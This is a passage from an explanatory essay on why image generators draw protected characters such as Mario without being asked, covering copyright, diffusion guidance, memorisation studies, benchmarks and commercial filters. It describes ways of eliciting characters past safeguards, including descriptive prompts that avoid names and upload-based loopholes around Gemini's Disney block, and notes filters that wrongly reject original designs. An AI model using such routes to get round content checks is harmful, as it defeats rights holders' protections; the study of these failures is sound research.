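American courts do not excuse unconscious copying. In the best-known case, *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), the publisher of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit by the Chiffons, sued the former Beatle George Harrison over the melody of "My Sweet Lord". Judge Richard Owen accepted that Harrison had not copied the song on purpose, but found that he had copied it subconsciously and held him liable. An appeals court upheld the decision, and another appeals court later applied the same principle to the singer Michael Bolton.

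An artist who independently creates something similar does not infringe, so if Harrison had never heard "He's So Fine", he would have been free to publish the same tune. Courts can't see what an artist remembers, so they usually infer copying from the similarity between the works and the artist's opportunity to encounter the earlier one. This inference is easier when the earlier work is famous. Harrison could hardly have missed a hit record, and an illustrator who submitted a moustached plumber in a red cap could not plausibly claim that the resemblance to Mario was a coincidence.

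Comedians are more forgiving of accidental copying than courts are. A comedian who admits to having absorbed a joke by accident and stops performing it can often settle the matter in a single conversation. In court, good faith may reduce what a defendant has to pay, but it does not remove liability, so it is sensible for artists to check finished work for resemblances to existing work.

### What an illustrator does with an ambiguous brief

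When the small game studio asks only for "a plumber in a video game", a competent illustrator has several ways to keep Mario out of the result, but each depends on knowledge or incentives that an illustrator may lack. How often working illustrators use these methods is much less well documented than the habits of comedians.

The illustrator first has to recognise that the brief, or the figure on the page, points to an existing character, which requires remembering the source. Almost every illustrator remembers Mario, but few would recognise a minor character from a forgotten game. They are also unlikely to reproduce in detail a character they have never seen. The riskiest cases are probably those in between, such as a picture that the illustrator studied years ago and no longer remembers. In the experiment with lists of ideas, people identified sources much better when they judged ideas one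 by one than when they were inventing, so it should help to finish the sketch and then compare it with the reference pictures and with well-known characters. Two reasons to check are the fear of a lawsuit and the embarrassment of having a client spot the resemblance.

The illustrator can also ask whether the studio holds a licence, and whether the picture will appear in the game or is a joke for the office wall. A parody might call for a plumber who clearly resembles Mario, while packaging for an original game would not. The illustrator needs some knowledge of the client and of which answers would change the drawing, because a client who gets too many questions may hire somebody else next time. The incentive to ask is mostly financial, since an email costs much less than redrawing the character after the studio's lawyer objects.

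Usually the illustrator changes the design. This requires a sense of which features belong to plumbers in general and which combination identifies Mario. The space-creature experiments suggest that people keep features even when they are trying to avoid them, so good intentions are not enough. It may be safer to start from a different body shape, age or period than to draw Mario and then adjust him. Professional pride also favours a thorough redesign, since illustrators get work by having something of their own to show.

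If the studio insists on a near-copy and has no licence, the illustrator can decline. Doing so takes at least a rough knowledge of the law, and often of the contract, because clients commonly require a promise that the work is original. An established illustrator can afford to lose a small commission and might gain some respect by refusing, but a beginner with rent to pay is under pressure to draw what the client wants. Comedy clubs that overlook theft by a popular performer face a similar financial temptation.

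Finally, the illustrator can credit the source. This makes sense for an homage, or when a colleague supplied the idea for the character. Credit would not make an infringing image of Mario lawful. It also depends on remembering where an idea came from, which people who plagiarise unconsciously have forgotten. The incentive to give credit comes mainly from colleagues, who may return the favour or complain if the credit is missing.

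### What the human standard amounts to

Human artists sometimes copy, so demanding that image generators never do would hold them to a higher standard than people meet. A good illustrator knows the customs of the trade and sometimes makes mistakes, but has strong reasons to avoid and correct them. Conscience is one of those reasons, though interviews cannot easily separate it from the fear of gossip, lost work or a lawsuit. What comedians say about cruise ships suggests that fear accounts for some of the good behaviour.

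These customs are local, which creates a further difficulty for a generator that serves everybody. A client who commissions a tattooist or a comedy writer also chooses that trade's customs. Someone who types "video game plumber" into a generator may be a fan, an advertiser or a tattooist looking for new designs, and the prompt does not show which. A drawing of Mario that a fan community would welcome, if it was credited and no money was involved, could get a game studio's illustrator fired.

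## Why generators draw protected characters nobody named

Mario appears in many of the pictures developers collect for training, including screenshots, box covers, toy adverts, fan art and photographs of people in costume. He turns up when someone asks for a video-game plumber because of what these pictures have in common and the words people wrote next to them, not because of any single picture.

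### From many pictures to one character

A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise in a captioned picture. With a character as common as Mario, this leads to unrequested copies in roughly four steps:

1. Pictures of Mario differ in pose, background and drawing style, but nearly all show a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls. When noise hides most of a picture, the caption is almost the only clue to its content, and the prediction with the smallest average error is one based on the shared features. Training therefore strengthens those features, while the poses and backgrounds largely cancel out.
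2. Captions rarely consist of a name alone. They also mention plumbers, video games or red caps. Training ties these ordinary words to the same features, because they accompany the same pictures.
3. A user types some of these words without the name, and the early predictions lean towards the features tied to them.
4. Once a rough cap and moustache have formed, the half-finished image resembles a noisy picture of Mario, so the later steps tend to fill in the rest of him.

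The model has learned something closer to a concept than to a stored picture, so it can draw Mario in poses that Nintendo never published. It may not even need official artwork in its training data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows a recognisable Spider-Man from a model whose training pictures were all Creative Commons photographs, although the prompt did name him.

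The second step probably causes the most trouble where one character dominates a subject. Games contain thousands of knights, so the words "video game knight" appear with many designs, and their distinctive features cancel out. Few well-known game characters are plumbers apart from Mario and his brother Luigi, so "video game plumber" appears mostly with their designs.

### Copying a single picture

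A model can also reproduce a specific picture, and early research on memorisation was mostly about this. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues' *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) compared generated images with training pictures and found that diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, sometimes copied them directly.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues then tried to extract such copies in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They picked the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training set of an early Stable Diffusion model, used the captions as prompts, and generated 500 images for each. They searched the resulting 175 million images for nearly identical groups, a sign that the model returned the same picture whatever noise it started from. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), the search found 94 confirmed copies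 by a strict measure and 109 when people checked by eye. That is about 0.03% of the pictures they tried, even though they had chosen the ones most likely to be memorised. The method worked best on pictures that occurred at least 100 times.

Carlini's group also tested whether models copy unusual pictures, as in Marcus and Southen's example of the otter photographer. They tried the 500 most unusual examples on each model and recovered three from Google's Imagen but none from Stable Diffusion, even after trying 10,000 there. So a model can copy an obscure picture, but in these tests it rarely did. These models are now several generations old, and larger ones may memorise more, so the results are weak evidence about the generators of late 2026.

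Because it was about privacy, the study deliberately counted only near-copies of training pictures as memorisation. A recognisable Mario in a new pose would not have counted, so a low extraction rate is weak reassurance for Nintendo. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, illustrates the privacy concern with a hospital whose model might leak patient data, and worries that lawyers cite his privacy papers as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they don't. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) likewise finds a good deal of confusion about how memorisation in the technical sense relates to copying in the legal sense, while some courts rely heavily on the technical research.

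### The Snoopy problem

Sag explains the difference with Snoopy, the beagle from the *Peanuts* comics. His "Snoopy problem" is that the more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it. Copyright in a photograph of a coffee cup covers only its particular details, such as the arrangement and lighting, and a model trained on thousands of such photographs is unlikely to reproduce one photographer's choices. Copyright in Snoopy, as in Mario, covers the character in any pose.

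Sag tested this on early versions of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. He gave Stable Diffusion the exact caption of a training photograph of orange macarons with a cup of coffee, and none of the results came close to the original. He asked both generators for a particular Salvador Dalí painting, and they produced obvious Dalí imitations but not the painting. Both did draw Snoopy when he asked for Snoopy lying on his red doghouse with Christmas lights.

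Generators draw protected characters nobody named partly because the traits that make a character protectable are largely the ones a model learns best. To decide whether copyright protected the Batmobile, an American appeals court asked in 2015 whether it had consistent, identifiable traits and some especially distinctive elements. A model learns much the same traits in training, including those a court would use to identify Mario, because they recur from picture to picture and learning them reduces its error.

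The problem also affects individual artworks. Sag also asked Midjourney for a black and white stencil of a little girl reaching for a heart-shaped red balloon, without mentioning the street artist Banksy. The results were strikingly similar to Banksy's well-known picture, which circulates in many slightly different versions with similar descriptions. Developers can make generators less likely to copy single pictures by removing duplicates from the training data, but He and colleagues point out that this does not work for characters, because pictures of the same character differ from one another.

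### How guidance strengthens the association

Most diffusion generators also use a technique that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely and, as a side effect, makes them less varied. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe how it works. During training, software deletes some captions at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. When the generator draws, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

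*guided prediction = prediction without prompt + weight × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)*

At a weight of 1, this is just the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At a weight of 3, the generator takes the difference that the prompt makes and triples it. (Ho and Salimans start their scale at zero, so their 2 is a 3 here.)

In the ideal case, the probability of drawing a given kind of picture is then proportional to

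*how common that kind is × (how likely the prompt is for that kind)^weight*

The likelihood in brackets is the chance that a picture of that kind would have the prompt as its caption. At weight 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability using new evidence. Higher weights favour the pictures that a classifier would most strongly associate with the prompt, as *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) explains.

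Suppose a model knows only two video-game plumbers, Mario and one whom nobody owns, and has learned that they are equally common. The prompt "video game plumber" has a likelihood of 0.6 for Mario and 0.2 for the other plumber. Because the two are equally common, only the likelihoods affect the result:

| Weight | Mario | Other plumber | Mario's share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
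| 3 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | about 96% |
| 7.5 | about 0.022 | about 0.000006 | over 99.9% |

Without extra guidance, one picture in four shows the other plumber. With a guidance weight of 3, about one in 28 does. Weights like this are realistic, since He et al. used 3 for three of the models they tested, and Hoag et al. used 7.5 for the downloadable ones they tested.

Raising the guidance weight amplifies only how well a character fits the prompt. How common Mario is counts once in the formula, whatever the weight, so guidance does not favour him just for being common. If the prompt fitted both plumbers equally well, each would get half the pictures at any weight. Guidance can also work against Mario. Suppose the user adds that the plumber is a tall woman in a green raincoat, and his likelihood falls to 0.05 while the other plumber's stays at 0.2. His share is then 20% at weight 1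 and less than 2% at weight 3. Short, generic prompts are riskier because they leave the most typical character as the most likely result.

Real guidance does not follow this arithmetic exactly. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proved that two common ways of running a diffusion model give different results under guidance, and that neither matches the ideal formula. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) attributes the mismatch to the way guidance applies the formula separately at each noise level, because the resulting targets do not form a consistent path towards the ideal result. Ho and Salimans had already warned that the network's two predictions need not correspond to any real classifier.

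The evidence supports the general direction better than the exact percentages. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 became less varied as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5. The example also assumes a diffusion model. Developers now use similar guidance well outside image diffusion, but even a generator without guidance could learn to connect plumbers with Mario.

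### Film stills from a single word

The best-known demonstrations come from Marcus and Southen. In December 2023, Southen typed short prompts about particular films into a test release of Midjourney version 6 and got images nearly identical to shots from those films. This showed that the model could reproduce protected material when asked. Marcus and Southen then left out the names of films and characters and still got Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and others. The single word "screencap" was enough to produce images that closely resembled film frames. DALL·E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, drew a range of familiar characters when given the prompt "animated toys".

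Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks, and other people reported similar results within two days of their first report. Critics could object that they selected their examples, since Southen was searching for copies and the article does not give the number of prompts that produced nothing recognisable. Marcus and Southen largely accept this point, since they compare such outputs to existence proofs in mathematics, which show that something can happen but not how often.

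Some of the test prompts implicitly asked for existing material. A screencap is a still from existing footage, so someone who asks for one has little reason to object to getting a film frame. Similarly, "golden droid from a classic sci-fi movie" describes a character from an existing film, and it produced C-3PO from *Star Wars*, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt*. "Video game Italian", which produced Mario, and "animated sponge", which produced SpongeBob SquarePants, are better tests because a user could easily want an original character.

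The Decoder also describes a two-step case in ChatGPT. A user asked for concept art for a video game about a plumber exploring mysterious pipes full of treasure. The first image was largely harmless, with only a red cap hinting at Mario. The user then asked for the character to look into the camera, and the new image showed a perfect copy of Mario. The second request gave no new information about the plumber's appearance, but it required the model to draw a face, and the model drew the one associated with the cap and the pipes.

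The same article reports that Marcus and Southen's prompts produced copies in Microsoft's product but acceptable results in ChatGPT. Piltch's plumber prompt produced Mario in both products. Single attempts are unreliable evidence because results vary with the wording, the starting noise and the software around the model.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, give more examples. A prompt for a man in a cartoon mouse costume at an amusement park produced Mickey Mouse, and one for men in red and yellow iron armour produced Iron Man. They too present these as illustrations and do not report how often such outputs occur.

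### Which words evoke a character

He and colleagues replaced this sort of hunting with a systematic test. It covered 50 characters, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario, from 18 studios and subsidiaries. They ran most of their experiments on Playground v2.5, a freely available model, and used another AI model, GPT-4V, to detect the characters. On a sample of 200 pictures, its results matched the majority view of six of the researchers 82.5% of the time, so the counts are approximate.

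To find the words that evoke a character, researchers asked GPT-4 for 50 keywords about each one and ranked them in several ways. One method measured how close each word was to the character's name in the image model's numerical representation of text. Another counted how often the word appeared with the name in a large collection of text or captions. The most effective words were those that often appeared with the name in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images. They usually worked better than words selected using text-only collections, as one would expect if models learn these associations from captions.

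The average number of characters that appeared, out of 50, depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | Characters recognised |
|---|---|
| The character's name | about 30 |
| 50 keywords, no name | about 30 |
| Description of about 60 words, no name | about 21 |
| Five words that often accompany the name in LAION | about 20 |
| 10 keywords, no name | 14 |

Five well-chosen words evoked characters almost as well as a paragraph did, and a long list of keywords worked as well as the character's name. In another comparison, He and colleagues generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by closeness to the name in the model's text encoding. The closest descriptions evoked about 25 characters, and the most distant evoked 16.

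When the researchers changed one letter in each name, only 8 of the 50 characters appeared, and with three wrong letters only one did. Adding words such as "dancing" made little difference as long as the name was correct. A human illustrator would recognise "Maruo" as Mario and be alert to the copyright risk. The model could fail to draw Mario from a nearly correct name, yet draw him from two ordinary words. This fits a system that has learned which strings of text go with which pictures, and it means a character's name is a poor guide to what a prompt will produce.

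### Six characters and five judges

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, tested image generators with six characters from the world's highest-earning entertainment franchises: Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Hulk, Mario, Batman and Superman. For each one, they had GPT-4 write prompts describing a similar character without using the name. Downloadable models received 100 different descriptions per character and commercial systems received 20. The researchers relied on five people who knew the characters, rather than on software, to judge whether each image resembled the relevant one.

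When the prompt gave the name, nearly every picture showed the character. With descriptions alone, the results from April 2024 varied enormously:

| Generator | Mario | Spider-Man | Iron Man | Superman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 95% | 100% | 93% | 89% |
| DALL·E 3 in Microsoft Designer | 45% | 100% | 92% | 71% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 35% | 83% | 52% | 54% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 82.6% | 81.4% | 30% | 89.4% |
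| Stable Diffusion XL | 9.6% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 93.8% |

Stable Diffusion XL drew Mario every time a prompt named him, so it had learned the character, but it drew him less than a tenth of the time from descriptions alone. The same model drew Superman from nearly every description. A model that has learned a character therefore won't necessarily draw him unasked. That depends on which words the model has tied to him. Part of the gap between models may come from the test, because the descriptions for the Stable Diffusion models had to be shorter.

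The figures for the commercial generators come from only 20 pictures per character, so the difference between 35% and 45% for Mario could easily be chance. Midjourney's 95% is too far from both to be explained so easily by chance.

Fame also seems to matter. When asked for characters by name, Stable Diffusion XL drew 33 of the 50 that He and colleagues tested and all six of the superstars that Wang and colleagues tested. The two studies judged the images differently, which may explain some of the gap. But Hoag and colleagues used one method throughout and found in March 2026 that more popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less popular ones.

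### How often innocent requests go wrong

Nearly all the descriptive prompts in these experiments were based on a particular character. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 whom to describe, and one of its prompts for Mario specifies, without naming him, a plump plumber with a thick black moustache, a bright red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls, in front of mushroom-shaped houses. A human illustrator given this prompt might well draw Mario too, or ask whether the client wanted him. The five words used by He and colleagues look more like something an ordinary user would type, but the researchers chose them because they are associated with a particular character.

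The percentages therefore measure how often a generator draws Mario for someone who has described Mario. They don't measure how often it draws him for someone who just wanted a plumber. That rate is almost certainly lower when averaged over everything people ask for, because most requests are not for something that one character dominates.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published that second figure. Hoag and colleagues list inadvertent copying as one of the situations they want to capture, but their descriptions, which produced a recognisable subject 27–28% of the time, also started from a chosen target. The study by He and colleagues included 200 ordinary prompts from a public set, but the researchers picked ones that seemed unlikely to cause copyright problems and used them only to check whether software could tell harmless requests from risky ones.

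Researchers counting copies across real prompts would have to exclude users who wanted a famous character and avoided the name to get past a filter, but that intent is hard to judge from a prompt alone. They would also need a way to recognise obscure characters, or they would miss the copies that users are least likely to notice. The companies that run the generators have the records needed for such a count.

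Even a very low rate could mean a lot of copies. People make 3 billion images each week with OpenAI's models. If one in 10,000 showed a protected character the user had not asked for, that would be 300,000 images a week.

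## How well the safeguards in use work

A company that runs an image generator can block a request before generating an image, or check the finished image before the user sees it. In January 2024, Tom's Hardware tried six generators and found fairly strong guardrails only on ChatGPT. By March 2026, all eleven commercial generators that Sony's researchers tested refused at least some requests for protected subjects. It is harder to establish how much these refusals help, because companies publish little about copyright and the software researchers use to count copies makes many mistakes.

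### Three checks around one model

According to OpenAI's system card, ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses a language model to check the request, then a separate monitor to check the inputs to the image model and the finished picture. OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about a prompt's intent and the content policies. The system also analyses text and uploaded pictures together to catch malicious edits.

Checking the finished picture matters most when a user asks for a video-game plumber, because the request contains nothing that a prompt filter would block.

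OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had designed to produce prohibited pictures. With Sunburst, one of the product's two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture and the checks blocked 21.9%. In the remaining 1.09%, an unsafe picture would have reached the user. The figure was 1.41% for the other model, Flare, and 1.64% for the previous product, ChatGPT Images 2.0. These differences could be due to chance.

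The checks blocked more than 99% of the sexual prompts that did not end in a harmless picture, and about 78% of prompts about wrongdoing, such as help with a crime. The gap is approximate because some of these categories are small, but it makes sense because nudity is visible in the picture, while wrongdoing, like copyright infringement, often depends on what the picture is for.

None of OpenAI's published categories covers copyright, so the 1.09% doesn't measure how often the system draws Mario. The categories include violence, hate, self-harm, political content and a mixed group for things like fabricated pictures of real people. OpenAI also doesn't report how many acceptable requests the new checks refuse, although it published that figure for GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025.

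### What other companies disclose

Google's documentation for developers has a similar gap. Google Cloud lists the categories its filters check for in prompts and pictures, and the closest one to intellectual property is "celebrity", which covers photorealistic pictures of famous people. The list doesn't mention copyright, characters or logos.

Another page, Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, lists the reasons the software may stop without returning a picture. One is that the picture "may be a recitation from a source". The wording suggests a check for copies of particular images, which could catch the otter photograph but might miss Mario in a new pose. Google doesn't explain on that page how the check works or how often it stops a picture.

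Developers who build products on Google's Imagen models can change the level of filtering, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, so two apps that use the same model may block different requests.

Midjourney's main disclosure was its admission in court that it had taken no technical measures specific to the studios' characters. Sony's researchers didn't test any model from Midjourney, Adobe or Elon Musk's xAI, so their results don't show how well those companies' safeguards work.

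### Sony's test of fourteen generators

In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues ran the broadest independent test, which they published in July. They chose 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 43 cartoon and manga characters, 39 logos, 38 superheroes and villains, and 35 video-game characters. Each subject had nine prompts (1,809 in total), three that named it and six that only described it. The researchers sent the prompts to 14 generators, normally made two pictures per prompt, and had software judge whether each picture contained a recognisable protected subject.

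Sony has an interest in showing that other companies' generators copy, because it is a rights holder. It makes films, music and games, including a game series starring Aloy, one of the characters in the test. But Hoag and colleagues note that their prompts may have made the guardrails look stronger than they are. Prompts that named the subject also included its category and origin, such as the company behind a character, which gave filters extra clues.

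The table gives each generator's refusal rate and occurrence rate. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the approximate share of unrefused prompts that produced a protected subject.

| Generator | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate | Share of unrefused prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (downloadable) | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| PixArt-Sigma (downloadable) | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (downloadable) | 0% | 44% | 44% |
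| Stability AI Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 38% |
| Stability AI Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 41% |
| Stability AI Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 42% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 22% |
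| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Average | 12% | 34% | |

Most generators had an occurrence rate between 30% and 45%. Seven of the eleven commercial generators, including all of Google's and Stability AI's, did no better than FLUX.1-dev, which anyone can download and run without a filter. The three that refused most often, from Amazon and Runway, had some of the lowest occurrence rates.

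Titan had a low occurrence rate, but it refused half of all prompts. When it did produce an image, a protected subject appeared about as often as in images from FLUX.1-dev. This comparison is a little unfair to Titan, because the prompts that passed its filters were not a random selection. The test also included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how many ordinary requests Amazon's filters would refuse.

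DALL·E 3 is an exception because it refused only 11% of prompts but had an occurrence rate of 18%, about the same as Runway's. OpenAI may have kept the rate low by rewriting prompts, as ChatGPT's hidden instructions apparently required. Hoag and colleagues note that rewriting is the only safeguard that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 documentation specifically links to intellectual property. Rewriting is also closer than refusal to what an illustrator does, since the client still gets a picture. But the rate may instead be low because DALL·E 3 is worse at drawing some of the subjects. GPT Image 1, OpenAI's newer model, refused more prompts but produced protected subjects more than twice as often.

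### Names, descriptions and logos

When requests named a protected subject, the generators produced it about half the time on average. The published averages imply that they refused about a fifth of these requests. When requests described a chosen subject without naming it, the generators refused 7–8% and produced a recognisable subject in 27–28% of cases.

Three generators from Amazon and Runway refused about 80% of requests that named a protected subject. Most of the named requests they accepted were for logos, and they refused almost every request that named a character or celebrity. Companies can evidently block requests that name famous characters. The three generators refused prompts that described a subject without naming it much less often, and they produced protected subjects at similar rates whether or not the prompt gave a name.

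They did refuse some descriptions, so their safeguards probably include more than a list of names. Titan refused 29% of descriptions about 30 words long and 42% of those about 60 words long, possibly because extra detail gave its filters more to react to. But Hoag and colleagues could not tell which layer had stopped a request, because the companies' software returns only a general code for content moderation. Google's Nano Banana did not return even that, so the researchers had to treat its "unknown" errors as refusals.

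Results also varied with the type of subject:

- **Superheroes and villains** were the subjects that generators refused most often. Even so, descriptions of them produced a recognisable character almost half the time, compared with a little over a quarter for video-game characters.
- **Logos** had the lowest refusal rate on average. The three strictest generators refused only 1–2% of logo prompts. DALL·E 3 went the other way and refused 24% of them, more than in any other category.
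- **Celebrities** rarely appeared when the prompt left out the name. Only 7–8% of descriptions produced a recognisable one. Some descriptions were too generic to identify anybody, and developers may also have removed famous faces from training data or altered them in the output.

Hoag and colleagues show some of the results for three subjects across all 14 generators, with four prompts for each generator. In 56 attempts at Wonder Woman, the generators refused 15 times, drew a recognisable Wonder Woman 40 times and drew somebody else once. For the actor Daniel Craig, they refused 7 times, drew him recognisably 19 times and drew some other man 30 times. Filters are nearly the only thing that keeps Wonder Woman out of a picture when a user asks for her or describes her. Craig's face is also protected because generators often draw another man instead, though this is partly because some descriptions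 of him are vague.

The refusal rate was only 1.2 times as high for more popular subjects as for less popular ones. The researchers had expected a much larger gap, because companies are likely to list famous subjects first when they build filters. The result is mildly encouraging for owners of lesser-known characters, but the test didn't cover very obscure works, such as the otter photograph, because a language model chose the subjects and could list only those it had information about.

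By late 2026, several of the tested models were out of date. OpenAI had released Images 2.0 and 2.5, and Google had released Nano Banana 2. No comparable test of these newer models appears to exist.

### How many mistakes the detector makes

The occurrence rates depend on Qwen3-VL, a freely available model that can answer questions about pictures. Hoag and colleagues chose it from 14 candidates after a trial on 14,809 pictures that people had labelled. Of these, 6,885 contained the subject that the researchers had searched for or tried to generate. Qwen3-VL answered correctly for 67.7% of the pictures and had an F1 score of 71.3%.

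F1 combines recall, the share of protected subjects that the detector flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The two published scores are enough to work out both:

1. An accuracy of 67.7% means that about 4,780 of the 14,809 answers were wrong.
2. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same number plus the wrong answers. For F1 to be 71.3%, there must have been about 5,940 correct flags.
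3. The detector therefore found 5,940 of the 6,885 subjects, a recall of about 86%, and missed 945.
4. The other wrong answers, about 3,840, were false alarms. They make up about 48% of the 7,924 pictures without the subject.
5. Precision is 5,940 divided by all 9,780 flags, or about 61%.

A false alarm rate of 48% would make the detector useless as a filter. Suppose a company ran it on 10,000 ordinary pictures, of which 200 (2%) showed a protected subject. It would catch about 172 of these, but it would also wrongly flag about 4,700 of the other 9,800, so more than 96% of its flags would be false. Because protected subjects are so rare among the pictures, even a false alarm rate of 8% would produce 784 false flags alongside the 172 correct ones.

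The trial was probably much harder for the detector than ordinary traffic would be, though. More than half of the pictures without the subject were failed attempts by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to draw it, so many presumably resembled it. The rest came from web searches for the subject. Some of the pictures contained a different protected subject. The detector was meant to find any character, celebrity or logo, but the labels recorded only whether the intended one was there. If a search for one superhero returned a picture of another, a correct detection would count as a false alarm.

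The 48% false alarm rate is too high an estimate for the benchmark's own pictures. Descriptions of celebrities led to a flagged picture only 7–8% of the time, so the detector's false alarm rate for those pictures cannot be much above 8%. It may be higher for cartoon characters, where a cap and a moustache can be enough to suggest Mario.

This matters for the headline result on descriptive requests. After allowing for refusals, the detector flagged about 30% of the pictures that those requests produced. How many really showed a protected subject depends on its false alarm rate:

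*true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)*

| False alarm rate | True share of pictures with a protected subject |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 34% |
| 10% | about 26% |
| 20% | about 15% |

All three rows assume that recall stays at 86%. A false alarm rate of 48% would make the estimated true rate negative, which is another sign that the 48% figure does not apply here. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half the published one to slightly above it. Large differences between generators are more trustworthy, because the same detector judged all of them.

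### Telling Mario from another plumber

False alarms are a particular problem for people who want an original character of a familiar type. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, tested seven models on such cases. They collected 200 pictures each for Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario. Some showed the character, and others showed a recognisably different figure who shared some of his features. People labelled the pictures, and ten participants settled a sample of difficult ones by majority vote.

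The models found nearly all the real characters but also flagged many pictures that did not show them, and their precision ranged from 37% to 82%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had a recall of 100% for every character. When it judged the pictures without first seeing labelled examples, its precision for Mario was 64%, about what a detector would get by flagging every picture, because Mario appeared in about 64% of them. For the other four characters, its precision was almost as close to the share of pictures that showed the character.

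Labelled examples improved the results, and with them GPT-4o mini reached a precision of 82% and a recall of 93% for Mario, the best result in the study. Those figures still imply that it mistook more than a third of the other plumbers for him. Xu and colleagues afterwards asked it for a plausible reason for one of these mistakes, and its answer listed a similar hat, moustache, overalls and gloves. This may not be what caused the mistake, but it fits the general pattern of relying on a few striking features.

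An illustrator designing a new plumber character may well keep the overalls, since plumbers wear them. A filter that identifies Mario by overalls and a moustache would reject the illustrator's careful redesign as well as a copy of Mario.

These detectors date from 2024 and early 2025, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since then. A company can also train its monitor for the task, as OpenAI has done for its own policies. The monitors in use in late 2026 may therefore be much better at telling similar characters apart, but none of the companies has published a precision or recall figure for copyright.

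Xu and colleagues also tried to keep a character out of the picture without refusing the request. They gave Stable Diffusion XL a negative prompt containing the character's name. A negative prompt is a second piece of text that the software steers the picture away from. Five people judged the results. For descriptions of Superman, an improved version of the method cut the share of pictures recognisable as Superman from 93.8% to 4%, and the pictures matched their descriptions almost as well as before. The method works only if somebody knows in advance which character to exclude.

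### How Google's tools came to refuse Disney characters

In December 2025 Disney sent Google a legal letter demanding that it stop its AI tools from producing Disney characters (Android Authority, *Disney tells Google to stop using its characters in AI images*, 11 December 2025). In the 32-page letter, Disney compared Google's models to a "virtual vending machine" for its property, according to TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters*. It also wanted Google to stop training on Disney's works and to build systems to prevent future copying. Google replied that it trained on public data from the web and already offered rights holders tools such as Content ID.

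Journalists at Android Authority could still get Disney characters from Google's Gemini app on 13 and 23 December. By 11 February 2026, Gemini was refusing such requests with a message about "concerns from third-party content providers". In tests for Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation*, Gemini refused every Disney request, including subtle ones, but readily drew Shrek, who belongs to a different studio.

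Others found the block less complete. Haughton reports in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* that Gemini refused to draw Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana but still drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck at Disney's theme parks. The expired copyright in the earliest Mickey does not explain this, because Donald, who first appeared in 1934, is still under copyright and the pictures imitated Disney's official style. TechRadar also mentions limited loopholes that involved uploading a picture with a typed request.

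The two sets of tests may have differed in wording or timing, and neither outlet reports how many prompts it tried. But both show that a company that had let anyone generate images of Elsa could block them within about two months of a legal threat. This supports the studios' claim that developers can prevent much of the copying if they choose to.

The block also shows that this kind of filter has little in common with an illustrator's restraint. An illustrator who avoids Elsa because she is someone else's character would avoid Shrek for the same reason. Google's system treated them differently, presumably because one owner had sent a letter. The filter follows a stated norm about particular companies' property, so it doesn't protect characters whose owners haven't complained.

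In March, Hoag and colleagues tested Google's models through its developer service. Nano Banana refused only 11% of their prompts, and Imagen 4 refused 5%. Most of the subjects in the prompts did not belong to Disney, and Google may have applied the new block only in its consumer apps.

### Repairs after the complaint

In February 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, promised to add blocks for famous characters and celebrities to its video generator Seedance 2.0. The promise came after Disney and Paramount Skydance sent legal letters, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). In July 2026, Google added image generation to Google Earth and withdrew it a day later over policy violations that did not involve copyright. Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, reports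 that Google planned to restore the feature with stricter guardrails.

Large studios can get this kind of response because they have lawyers who write letters and characters that everybody recognises. Individual artists and small publishers have a harder time:

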